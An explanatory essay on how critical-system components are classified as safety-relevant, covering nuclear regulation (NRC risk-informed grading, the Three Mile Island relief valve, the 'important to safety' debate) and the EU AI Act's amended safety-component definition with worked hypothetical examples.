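# Defining and revising which parts of a critical system count as safety-relevant

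## What a safety classification decides

Safety classification means sorting the parts of a hazardous system into categories that determine how strictly engineers must design, test, change and report on each part. Nuclear engineers have done this since the early days of reactor design, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes the aim as identifying the equipment needed to protect people from radiation, either by preventing accidents or by limiting the damage when they happen. The aircraft and car industries have their own schemes. Developers of advanced AI have begun to do something comparable, mostly under policies they wrote themselves.

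Organisations classify parts by safety relevance because the strict category is expensive. Parts in that category get special treatment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defined special treatment in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice. They cover particular tests and examinations, documentation, qualified staff and independent oversight. Much of this treatment replaces tests that nobody can run. An operator cannot stage a reactor accident to see whether a valve closes, so the rules require evidence of how the manufacturer built the valve and how the plant has maintained it.

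The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, the cost study behind the 2004 rule, compares prices for safety-related and commercial parts. "Safety-related" is the US legal term for equipment that a plant relies on for a short list of functions during defined accidents. The agency took the prices from a presentation at a nuclear engineering conference and from a public meeting, both in 2002. At the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, a pair of flow guides for one valve cost $34,000 as safety-related items and $842 as commercial ones. At Surry, in Virginia, a safety-related three-inch steel gate valve cost $7,000, while a similar commercial valve cost $130. If the plant bought a commercial valve and did the qualifying work itself, the cost was $800.

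The figures are old and came from companies that stood to gain from looser rules, so they are probably among the more striking available. Part of the nuclear premium also pays for better metal. Cadwallader (2011), in *Preliminary Cost Information for Nuclear Components*, put nuclear-grade steel at up to ten times the price of typical industrial steel, and gave the alloy as one reason, alongside quality assurance and test records covering the metal from foundry to finished component. But the two sets of flow guides were identical, so the only extra thing the plant got for forty times the price was evidence.

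Deciding which parts deserve this also takes labour. NRC staff estimated from pilot projects that three people would need about two weeks to prepare the information on one plant system, and that a panel of five would then spend an average of three days reviewing it with them. That is more than fifty person-days for each system. An owners' group estimated that the whole exercise would cost $2.4 million for a site with one reactor, covering twelve systems over three years, and expected it to save about $1.1 million a year afterwards.

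The NRC allowed owners to relax the treatment of less important parts partly so that more attention could go to the important ones. An inspector who must treat a drain valve like the reactor vessel has less time for the vessel. The less important parts still have to work, but the agency accepted "a reduced level of assurance" that they will. An organisation that leaves a part out of the strict category therefore accepts weaker evidence about it, and whether that is a sound choice depends on how well it judged the part's importance.

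### Three decisions under one name

The word "classification" covers three decisions that are easily confused. One is where to draw the boundary between items covered by the safety rules and items left to ordinary practice. Organisations draw this boundary around activities as well as objects. In 2026 the NRC proposed to narrow the definition of "construction" of a nuclear plant to focus on work that can affect whether a part will perform a safety-significant function, and gave lower cost as one reason. The plant itself would be the same, but less of the building work would fall under the rules for construction.

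Items that count as safety-relevant are also graded. The IAEA recommends three classes but accepts schemes with more or fewer. An item's grade depends on factors such as how bad its failure would be and how often it will be needed. Two parts can therefore both count as safety equipment but get very different amounts of testing.

When a system changes, someone has to decide whether to revisit its safety classifications. The IAEA advises plants to review their classifications for relevant changes throughout the plant's life, and to keep the results and the reasons in a record that an auditor can check. That record is part of the baseline, the known state against which people judge later changes. Without the reasons, an engineer ten years later can see that a part has a low grade but not which assumptions the grade depends on.

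This decision is awkward when there is no settled procedure for it, as with cars. Months after regulators approve a car, its manufacturer can send out a software update that alters braking or steering. According to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), the existing functional-safety standard has no set process for recertifying a car's safety once it is on the road.

### Functions and parts, labels and significance

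Classification in a nuclear plant begins with safety functions, which are the things that must happen to prevent or limit harm. The IAEA lists three main ones for a reactor: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the reactor and the stored fuel, and keeping radioactive material confined. Engineers list the more detailed functions that each of these needs, rank them, and then identify the equipment that performs them.

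Engineers classify functions before parts because the two do not match one to one. Removing heat takes pumps, valves, a power supply and instruments, and an engineer who started from a parts list could easily overlook the power supply. A tank that serves two functions takes the class of the more important one.

Some parts have no safety function but still need a class, because their failure could disable something that does. The IAEA's guidance covers these parts. Under the same guidance, plants should put a device of the higher class, such as an automatic valve, between connected equipment of different classes so that problems on the lower-class side cannot spread. Software makes that separation harder to maintain. In the newer car designs that *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* surveys, emergency braking and lane keeping run on the same computer as the entertainment system.

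A part's category is also different from its safety significance. The category is a label in a record, and significance is how much the part contributes to overall risk. The two may not match because American engineers assigned the safety-related label using a fixed set of assumed accidents, while a later risk estimate can include many more. The $34,000 flow guides, for example, were labeled safety-related, but the plant could buy the cheap version once the NRC had accepted its case for relaxing the rules on parts of low significance.

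The opposite mismatch is more worrying because a part that matters gets ordinary care. The newest US reactor rules, published in March 2026 and found in *Title 10* of the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), have a category for such parts, "non-safety-related but safety-significant" equipment, which also gets special treatment. "Safety-relevant" is the useful term for the general idea, independent of any legal list. It covers anything whose failure, absence or change could materially alter the risk of serious harm.

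### A pump, its alarm and its scheduling software

A hypothetical chemical plant has a tank that releases toxic gas if it gets too warm. A pump sends cooling water round the tank, and an alarm sounds in the control room if the flow drops. Scheduling software proposes dates for the pump's maintenance. A supervisor approves each date, starts a standby pump and switches the main one off by hand. If cooling stops, the staff have six hours before gas escapes, and a technician walks past the flow gauge every two hours.

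The plant's engineers start from the function, which is keeping the tank cool. The pump does this, so they put it inside the boundary with the top grade. They also include the alarm, since the staff need to know when cooling has stopped, but they give it a lower grade because there are six hours to act and the technician would notice anyway. (The IAEA allows a similar step down for equipment that a plant needs only some time after an accident begins, if the plant can show the equipment is reliable enough.) They leave the scheduling software outside because it doesn't help cool the tank or alert the staff.

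Over the next year the plant makes three changes.

- The pump wears out and the plant installs an identical one, with the same paperwork. Staff check the installation, but the boundary and the grade stay as they were, even though this is the most important part of the three.
- To save money, the plant stops the technician's rounds at night. Nobody has touched the alarm. Its low grade depended on those rounds, though, so the engineers have to grade it again.
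- The software's vendor sends an update that lets the program switch the pump off by itself when a maintenance date arrives. The program still has no safety function, but an error in it can now stop the cooling. The boundary question, which the engineers thought they had settled, is open again.

A manager who assumed that anything outside the boundary could be changed freely would have let the update through without reviewing it. Watching only the top-graded part would have meant spending the year on the pump. The software's category no longer matches its significance, and this will remain so until someone reclassifies it.

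### The terms for AI systems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could cause deaths or significant damage to property, and frontier AI meets that definition in some deployments. Standards for cars and aircraft software tie the amount of checking to the level of risk. Frontier AI had no such standard when *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) came out, so developers had to decide for themselves how much checking was enough.

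The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines most of the basic terms. A model is a program that has learned patterns from data. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting those numbers. The first stage, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, which gives it positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same run can behave differently.

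People mostly use a model as part of a larger system, which adds an interface, filters and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The additions that matter most for classification are the system prompt and tools. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the system's operator places before the user's request. Tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, let the model act as well as answer.

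A system prompt can greatly influence what a model does, but it is not part of the model in the strict sense. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the model's boundary at its parameters, which change during training and usually stay fixed once the model is in use. A system prompt contains no parameters, so a safety rule that covers only "the model" would not cover it.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the developer ever releases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this as an area where outsiders know especially little. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. One example is being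 able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Thresholds are a form of grading, but they grade a whole model by its capabilities, whereas a nuclear plant grades each part by its function.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why classification schemes from older industries fit AI badly. Engineers specify what a pump must do and then build it, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data and its developer finds out what it can do by testing it. Nobody can fully trace a given ability to particular parameters, so it is hard to identify the parts that perform a function. One model also serves many uses, and its risks vary with the prompt, the tools and the setting, so the worst result of a failure may be a badly worded letter in one product and a deleted database in another. AI systems also change often.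 Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while an AI system is fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data), retrained, and given new data and tools, and a business that builds on another company's model may get a new version without notice.

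## Two tests for what belongs inside the boundary

Most safety rules use one of two tests to decide whether a part belongs inside the boundary. The purpose test includes a part if it is meant to prevent or limit harm. The consequence test includes a part if its failure could cause harm, whatever the part is for. Many parts pass both tests, and the disputes are about those that pass only one. The chemical plant described earlier has parts that pass both and parts that pass only one.

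| Part | Meant to prevent or limit harm? | Could its failure cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump | Yes | Yes |
| Flow alarm | Yes | Only if the cooling has also stopped |
| Scheduling software, before the update | No | Hardly, since a supervisor approves each date |
| Scheduling software, after the update | No | Yes, it can switch the pump off |

The alarm is typical of equipment that is needed only in an emergency. A smoke detector with a flat battery doesn't start a fire. If the consequence test counts only failures that do harm by themselves, it leaves out smoke detectors and a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. A looser version also counts failures that do harm in combination with something else. This version includes the alarm, but it also includes much more, because almost anything in a plant can contribute to an accident if enough other things go wrong.

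The purpose test is easier to apply, but the answer depends on whose purpose counts. A valve's manufacturer, the people who install it at a plant and the operators who use it in an emergency may each have a different purpose in mind.

### Three functions and a relief valve

American reactor law uses a version of the purpose test. Section 50.2 of the federal nuclear regulations defines safety-related equipment as equipment that a plant relies on to keep working during and after "design basis events", meaning the accidents, earthquakes and other events that its designers had to plan for. The plant must be relying on it for at least one of three functions, which the licence-renewal rule, *§ 54.4* of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists in full:

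1. keeping the reactor coolant pressure boundary intact (the vessel, pipes and valves that hold the pressurised cooling water);
2. shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down;
3. preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people outside the plant to radiation doses comparable to the reference levels in the regulations.

The list comes from an earthquake rule, where it identified the parts that had to survive the worst earthquake considered for a site. The NRC (1997) corrected section 50.2 after finding its wording inconsistent with that rule.

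A part's purpose here means its purpose in the plant, as recorded in the plant's safety analysis. An inspector can read the analysis to see whether it depends on a given valve, regardless of what the manufacturer intended the valve for.

In March 1979 a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it, and the accident badly damaged the reactor's core. According to the NRC's *Issue 70*, a later review of the reliability of such valves, designers had treated them as non-safety parts of the pressure control system because a plant did not need them to shut down safely or to limit an accident. *Technical findings and regulatory analysis related to generic issue 70* explains that they were there for operational flexibility and to keep the main safety valves from opening too often. Engineers knew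 a relief valve might leak or stick open, so they put a block valve upstream that could be shut instead, but this was also treated as a non-safety part.

The non-safety label was defensible under the purpose test but not under the consequence test, because a relief valve that will not close is in effect a hole in the pressure boundary, and keeping that boundary intact is the first function on the list. The label soon looked doubtful even under the purpose test. In 1983 NRC staff found that plants were relying on their relief valves to limit a design-basis accident, a burst steam generator tube, and questioned whether valves still classified as non-safety were acceptable for that role.

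The relief valve made the accident worse, and other non-safety parts started it and helped to end it. An NRC task force found that the accident began when trouble in a water-purification system cut off the supply to the steam generators. Operators later kept the core cool with pumps and steam generators in ways that the plant's safety analysis had not considered.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought this supported the consequence test. It intervened in the hearings on whether to restart the plant's other reactor. The NRC staff replied in testimony that Thadani, an NRC branch chief, later released in *Transmittal of Documents Requested Under FOIA 82-145* (1982). The group wanted the plant to identify every system that could cause or aggravate an accident, or that operators could use to limit one. It argued that all these systems should count as important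 to safety and meet every design criterion for the top grade.

The staff conceded that non-safety systems could affect the reactor's temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and so could cause or aggravate an accident. But they said this did not show that such failures alone could damage a core. At Three Mile Island, they said, the core damage had also required improper operation of the safety systems. They added that the systems the group had in mind already counted as "important to safety", a wider class than safety-related, and that only some systems in that class needed the top grade.

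The staff's answer is weak because of the word "alone". Operators do make mistakes, and a stuck valve matters most in a plant whose operators have misread the situation. The group's demand was flawed because it tied the boundary to the grade. If everything that could aggravate an accident had to meet the top standard, a water purifier would get the same treatment as the reactor vessel. The staff were right that a part can be inside the boundary without having to meet the top standard. But their answer depended on the wider class, and it was hard to say what belonging to that class involved.

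### "Important to safety"

The phrase dates from the 1971 General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for American reactor designs, where it refers to equipment that gives reasonable assurance that a plant can run without undue risk to the public. The criteria included a statement that some of the design requirements for this equipment had "not as yet been suitably defined", and that statement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

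After the accident, NRC staff proposed that plants list their important equipment and rank it, but the agency's commissioners left the proposal out of the measures they approved. In 1981 Harold Denton, the head of the NRC's reactor office, told his staff to use "important to safety" for the broad class of features that contribute in an important way to safe operation, in normal running as well as in accidents. Safety-related equipment was a subset of that class. According to the memo proposing these definitions, which is among the papers Thadani released, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had been especially critical of the existing terms as unclear. The memo also included an assurance that the definitions would not change any technical requirement.

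Electricity companies were still worried, because the meaning of the two terms had become an issue in licensing cases about quality assurance. The NRC (1984) replied in Generic Letter 84-01, which it sent to every company with a reactor licence or construction permit. Safety-related equipment had to meet detailed quality rules, and the rest of the important equipment had to meet a more general requirement. The agency added that its authority over a safety matter did not depend on either term.

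According to the letter, the staff had not specifically checked in past licensing reviews whether plants' quality programmes covered all the important equipment, because they thought normal industry practice was good enough for most of it. Where they found it wasn't, they imposed extra requirements case by case. In practice, then, most equipment in the wider class received no special treatment.

The NRC then tried to write a definition and gave up, as its own *Determining Which Structures, Systems, Components and Functions Are Important to Safety* (2022) recounts. In 1984 the commissioners called the history of the two terms "tortuous and somewhat inconsistent" and ordered a rule. They rejected the staff's first draft in 1985. By June 1987 three commissioners had voted on the second draft, two of them against it. Nothing more happened until 1991, when the agency closed the file after informal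 discussions suggested that the matter might no longer need settling.

Kurt Schaefer, a private citizen, reopened the question in 2015 by petitioning the NRC for a definition of "important to safety" and a set of criteria. The industry, he wrote, was on its "third generation of engineers and regulators with no clear definition". The regulations gave criteria for safety-related equipment but none for deciding which other equipment was important to safety, even though several rules applied to that other equipment. Of the twelve submissions the NRC received on the petition, seven opposed it, three supported it and two were from Schaefer himself.

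The NRC published the comments with its replies. Opponents argued that a single definition would confuse matters that each plant had already settled in its own licence. GE Hitachi, a reactor builder, wanted to remain free to set the scope of each requirement topic by topic. Supporters included a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes technical standards. It complained that one plant might demand tougher tests than another for similar equipment, at the manufacturers' expense. Gary Johnson, another private citizen, had studied accidents with serious core damage and found that many of the control systems and operator displays that contributed to them were not safety systems. He noted that the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, had also highlighted this. He warned that without a clear definition, independent checks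 on critical systems might not happen.

The NRC refused the petition in March 2022. It saw no safety benefit in a definition and thought that one could disrupt existing licences and reduce flexibility. It said that plants already had an established understanding of what was important and that it reviewed their classifications case by case. The agency had evidence that working topic by topic can improve safety. Many plants have switched to a fire rule based on risk estimates, and almost all of them made modifications that lowered the estimated frequency of core damage. Any non-safety-related equipment added in those modifications counted as important to safety.

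Still, the agency's reasons are hard to reconcile, because if everyone meant the same thing by the phrase, writing it down should have disrupted very little. The NRC also conceded to the engineers' group that plants might set different tests for important equipment that is not safety-related. Its evidence supports only the weaker claim that each plant knows its own list, not that plants share a common understanding. That is little help to an auditor who moves between plants or an engineer designing a new one. Plants that adopt risk-informed regrading must identify the non-safety-related parts that perform safety-significant functions, but the scheme is voluntary.

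### The European definition of a safety component

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses both tests. Its strictest duties, short of an outright ban, fall on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess, or if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

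The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition. A safety component is now a component of a product or AI system that meets either of two conditions:

- it fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property; or
- its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

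The first condition is the purpose test and the second is the consequence test. The amendment did not change the consequence test, which was already in the Act, but it added an explanation of "safety function" in terms of intended purpose.

Recital 7, in the explanatory preamble, adds that the provider determines this purpose. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. An AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product, and neither does a system intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience. The recital's clarification of "safety function" begins with "First", but no second point follows, and the recital contains no explanation of the consequence test. Purpose alone still does not settle the question, because a recital can guide how courts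 read a law but cannot override its articles. A provider who read only the recital could easily miss this.

Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with the same problem. Under Article 6(1a), AI systems do not qualify as safety components if they are used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), AI systems whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety do qualify, even if 6(1a) would otherwise exclude them.

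The amended definition has applied since 27 July 2026, the day the regulation entered into force. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the same date. The paragraphs in Article 6 apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's tracker, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, gives only the 2028 date, which would mislead a company selling AI to an electricity grid.

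For most companies the gap makes no difference, because the high-risk duties don't apply until the same dates. Aviation is an exception because the European Commission must already take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. It can use the new definition, but 6(1a) and 6(1b) do not yet apply.

Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger people is a safety component, however its provider describes it. This restores most of what Article 6(1a) removes, but two things may still be lost.

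The definition covers "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Suppose an AI program tunes a gas boiler to save fuel, and a fault in it could ruin the boiler without hurting anyone. The program meets the definition's second condition, but Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it, and 6(1b) does not clearly include it again. The current text favours the provider, though a court might decide that "health and safety" is shorthand for the definition's longer phrase, especially as recital 7 mentions property.

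The other gap is harm from a system that is working properly. Both the definition and 6(1b) require a failure or malfunction, so neither easily covers a system that does exactly what its designers wanted, with dangerous results.

How much 6(1a) excludes is also unclear. If a failure "would endanger" people whenever it could contribute to an accident along with other failures, 6(1b) restores nearly everything 6(1a) excludes, so 6(1a) has little effect. If the failure has to be dangerous by itself, 6(1a) excludes a lot. The Three Mile Island hearings involved the same disagreement, and the regulation does not resolve it.

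### A grid optimiser and a car assistant

Grid dispatch means deciding which power stations run, and at what output, so that supply matches demand. Suppose a company sells an AI system that does this more cheaply. Its stated purpose is performance optimisation, which suggests that the exclusion in 6(1a) applies.

That description omits the generating capacity that a dispatch program must hold in reserve to prevent blackouts if a power station fails. Part of what the system does therefore looks like a safety function, and it is doubtful that the system is used "solely" for non-safety aspects of optimisation. The provider could answer that the grid operator sets the reserve and the AI only finds the cheapest way to supply it. Both descriptions are honest, but the system's classification under the purpose test depends on which one is used.

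The consequence test depends less on the description and more on what surrounds the system. If the AI suggests a schedule and engineers check it before using it, a bad suggestion probably endangers no one. The same is true if the AI controls the power stations directly but a separate program rejects any schedule that would overload a line or use up the reserve. Without either check, an error could black out a city, including people who depend on medical equipment at home, and 6(1b) would apply. An intermediate case is harder. The engineers are formally in charge but have approved every suggestion for a year, and it isn't obvious that they would catch a bad one. The provider may not know which of these arrangements a customer has, or when the customer changes it. (Whether such a change reopens the classification is a separate question, which the Act handles partly through its rules on substantial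 modification.)

The car assistant is a voice program that answers questions, plays music and puts restaurant suggestions on the dashboard screen. Its purpose is convenience, so it fails the purpose test clearly. Under the consequence test the result depends on how things go wrong:

- The assistant freezes, the music stops and the driver carries on. There is no danger.
- A fault makes the assistant play music at full volume on a motorway, or cover the speedometer with a map. This is a malfunction that endangers people, so 6(1b) applies.
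- The assistant crashes and takes other programs with it. In some newer cars it would share a computer with emergency braking, in which case 6(1b) applies again.
- The assistant works perfectly. It suggests a restaurant, the driver looks down to read the reviews, and the car hits a cyclist.

The last is probably the most likely way for such a program to hurt someone, and the European wording handles it worst because nothing has failed. Calling a design that foreseeably distracts drivers a malfunction stretches the word, though a lawyer might argue for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' version of the test would have covered this case easily, since it included anything that could "cause or aggravate" an accident and did not require a failure.

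In practice, a provider would have to classify the assistant as a whole. The second and third cases are enough to make it a safety component if such faults are realistic, which depends on whether the carmaker has separated the assistant from the speedometer display and the brakes. Even if it is a safety component, most of the AI Act would not apply to it directly, because cars belong to a group of products for which separate sector laws are to incorporate the Act's requirements.

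### Whether to narrow the boundary

The European Union argues for narrowing the definition mainly on grounds of clarity. According to recital 7, providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and it risked classifying systems as high-risk that did not deserve it. The European Union also found that complying with the Act was more burdensome than expected, partly because technical standards were late.

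A purpose test also has practical advantages. A company knows what its product is for when it designs it, but may not know the setting well enough to judge the consequences of failure. The maker of a route-planning program, for example, might sell it to both a pizza chain and an ambulance service. Outsiders can also check a stated purpose to a degree, because under the Act it is established from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A consequence test with no limits takes in nearly everything, as the NRC staff's concession about non-safety systems suggests.

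One argument against the purpose test is that at Three Mile Island it left parts outside the boundary that mattered a great deal in the accident. Purposes also go out of date. Plants came to rely on the relief valves in an accident, and the chemical plant's scheduling software became able to stop the cooling, without anyone deciding to give either a safety role. Another problem, under the European rules, is that the provider determines the purpose and saves money if it is "convenience".

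The consequence test is the better guide to the boundary, because people inside and outside a plant care about the harm, not what the designer intended. It must be combined with the purpose test, or with a rule about failures in combination, to keep standby equipment inside. It also needs lighter requirements for marginal items, or organisations will be inclined to leave them out to avoid the burden. American reactor rules have allowed for this through a wider class of important equipment, though for decades they required little for most of the equipment in it. The AI Act is less flexible. Broadly the full set of duties applies to any system that qualifies as high-risk, and the Commission may relax them only where a product's own sector law protects people at least as well. The closest the Act comes to a lower grade is an exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, and even then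 the provider must document its assessment and register the system. Providers of AI for regulated products have no equivalent exemption.

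## Grading parts by how much they affect risk

Since 2004, section 50.69 of the US federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50.69) has allowed reactor operators to move some safety-related parts into a grade with less demanding requirements. A plant that wants to do this must first describe its method to the NRC and obtain a licence amendment. It must then record the basis for a part's new category before relaxing any requirement, so that an inspector can later see what the plant changed and why.

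The NRC rule sorts parts into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC), which combine the old label with an estimate of significance.

| | Safety-significant function | Only functions of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

A function is safety-significant if losing or degrading it could seriously affect risk, safety margins or defence in depth. Defence in depth means having several protections, so that safety never depends on one alone.

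RISC-1 parts keep all their special treatment. For RISC-2 parts, the plant must check that their treatment supports the reliability it has assumed for them. Treatment of RISC-4 parts does not change. For RISC-3 parts, the plant can drop the detailed quality-assurance rules, formal qualification for harsh conditions, several kinds of test and most event reporting. It must still inspect and test these parts periodically, correct faults, and have "reasonable confidence" that they would work in an accident.

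When the NRC issued the rule, it said that plants could not use it to remove functions or required equipment. A RISC-3 valve is still safety-related and must work in an earthquake.

### How the risk model ranks a part

The ranking starts with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the ways a plant could have an accident. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and work out which further failures would damage the core. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 50 years and then needs at least one of two pumps, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses the grid and both pumps 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/100 times per year, or twice in a million years. Adding up the frequencies of all such combinations gives the core damage frequency, the main measure of risk. A second total gives the frequency of large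 early releases of radioactive material.

Engineers can then change one part in the model and see what happens to the total. The standard method is in NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), also known as NEI 00-04, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association. It uses two importance measures:

- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = (base risk − risk if the part never fails) ÷ base risk. This is the share of the risk that would disappear if the part were perfect.
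- Risk achievement worth (RAW) = risk if the part has always failed ÷ base risk. This is the factor by which risk rises without the part.

A part is a candidate for the significant grade if its FV is above 0.005, meaning it accounts for more than half a percent of the risk, or if its RAW is above 2, meaning its loss would more than double the risk.

Two hypothetical parts belong to a plant whose base risk of core damage is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years.

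| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing when needed | about 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk if it never fails | 9.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Risk if it has always failed | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| FV | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| RAW | 1.5 | 20 |
| Candidate grade | low | significant |

FV is roughly the chance of failure multiplied by (RAW − 1). Part B fails much less often but does much more harm when it fails, so the parts contribute the same share of today's risk. Part B is high only on RAW, but that is enough for it to count as safety-relevant.

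RAW matters because part B's good record may result from the treatment the plant wants to relax. If both parts began to fail once in 100 attempts, part A would raise the plant's risk by about 0.3% and part B by about 19%. At the South Texas Project, the plant that pioneered this kind of regrading, the refuelling water tank is a real example of a part like B. It almost never fails, and staff would have graded it lower on judgement alone, but its RAW put it in the top category.

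Parts can also fail together. In NEI's worked example, losing one valve multiplies the risk by 1.7, which is below the cut-off. If a common cause stops that valve and two identical ones from opening, the risk is multiplied by 54. NEI sets a separate RAW cut-off of 20 for such joint failures, so all three valves are candidates for the significant grade.

The cut-offs have little theory behind them. In February 2001, an NRC advisory committee questioned South Texas's engineers about theirs (transcript in NRC, *South Texas Project Exemption Request*, 2001). The engineers said the values came from an industry guide and agreed well with their own judgement. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, concluded that the numbers were reasonable but had no real technical basis.

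He also pointed out that both measures are relative to the plant's own risk. Part B adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the yearly risk when it fails. In a plant with a base risk of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, the same part would have a RAW of 1.95 and an FV far below the cut-off, so it would get the low grade. A more dangerous plant could therefore end up with fewer "significant" parts. The engineers answered that a plant with numbers like that has bigger problems and should start by re-examining its model. That is fair, but it means the grades are only meaningful if someone also checks the plant's total risk.

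### From a ranking to a decision

A low score makes a part only a candidate for the low grade. Engineers recalculate the scores with more pessimistic and more optimistic assumptions about human error, failures with a common cause, and maintenance, in case the original assumptions made the part seem less important than it is. They then check defence in depth for each safety-related candidate by assuming that the part, and any identical low-graded parts in the same system, have failed. The backup that must remain depends on how often the plant would need it. For an event expected at least once a decade, such as a reactor trip, the plant needs two other systems with built-in redundancy, or at least three separate trains of equipment. For a large pipe break, one redundant automatic system is enough.

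The measures above change one part at a time, but a plant that relaxes treatment will do so for thousands of parts, so the next test covers all the low-graded parts at once. NEI suggests multiplying their failure rates by three to five and recalculating the total risk. The rule requires any increase to be "small".

A panel then makes the final decision. It must include expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The panel can raise a part's grade if it thinks experience justifies this, but it can't lower a significant grade that comes from the main risk model or the defence-in-depth check. If the part ranked highly only in the fire or earthquake model, the panel may consider an average across all hazards, weighted by how much risk each contributes. For example, a part might have an FV of 0.02 for fires, which make up a tenth of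 the plant's risk, and 0.001 for everything else. Its average would be 0.0029, so the panel could grade it low.

The plant has to grade whole systems, because an engineer looking at a part alone might miss a function it serves. This also stops the plant from picking out only the expensive parts. Afterwards, it must review changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages. If test results show RISC-3 parts approaching the failure rates assumed in the calculation, the plant must adjust their treatment or their category.

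### The South Texas Project

In 1997 the NRC let the South Texas nuclear plant relax quality assurance for parts of low significance, but the savings were disappointing because replacements still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh conditions and pressure equipment. In 1999 the plant asked for exemptions from many of those rules.

By then its staff were well into the grading. They assessed about 43,000 components in 29 systems across the plant's two reactors in 18 to 20 months. The reactors are nearly identical and each has three matching trains of safety equipment, which sped up the work. According to *10CFR50.69 Implementation Guidance for Treatment of Structures, Systems, and Components* (2006), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, 76% of the safety-related components proved to be of low significance and 24% significant. Of the components that were not safety-related,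 1% proved significant.

Individual systems differed widely from these averages. In the reactor coolant system, which holds the water around the core, 66% of the safety-related parts stayed significant, and 14% of the others were significant too. In the containment spray system, hardly any part of either kind was significant. Even the 1% matters, because in a plant with 20,000 parts outside the safety-related list, it would mean that 200 significant parts had been left off.

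EPRI compared South Texas with two pilot plants and took the similar results as a sign that the grading was valid. But in the charging system, which feeds water to the reactor, South Texas and Surry graded different shares of the safety-related parts as significant, 8% at one plant and 22% at the other. Even a close match would not show that the grades were right, since the plants could have made the same mistakes.

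The NRC (2001) granted most of the exemptions that August, with conditions. The plant could change its grading method without permission unless the change would make the method worse at finding significant parts. It had to report even the permitted changes within 60 days and give reasons for them. The NRC refused to exempt the plant from describing its quality programme in its safety report or from submitting changes to that programme for approval. It therefore relaxed the treatment of parts while keeping the record-keeping requirements, which distinguish this kind of regrading from relabelling without evidence.

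### Grades that can only go up

In Finland, by contrast, plants assign parts to five classes by fixed rules and then use the risk model to check the result, according to *Comparison and Examples of Risk-informed Safety Classification in Different Countries* (Helander, 2024). If a part in a low class turns out to matter for risk, the plant may have to move it to a higher class. Plants generally do not lower a part's class based on the model.

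Helander gives results for three systems at an unnamed American plant with several reactors:

| System | Safety-related parts found to be of low significance | Other parts found to be significant |
|---|---|---|
| Residual heat removal | 1,405 of 3,082 (46%) | 27 of 1,377 (2%) |
| Main steam | 948 of 1,763 (54%) | 294 of 3,088 (10%) |
| Ventilation | 1,398 of 1,404 (99.6%) | 1 of 2,585 (0.04%) |

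Overall, 60% of the safety-related parts moved to the lighter grade, and 322 of the others turned out to be significant. Another 3,251 parts were still ungraded because they connect to systems the plant had not yet assessed.

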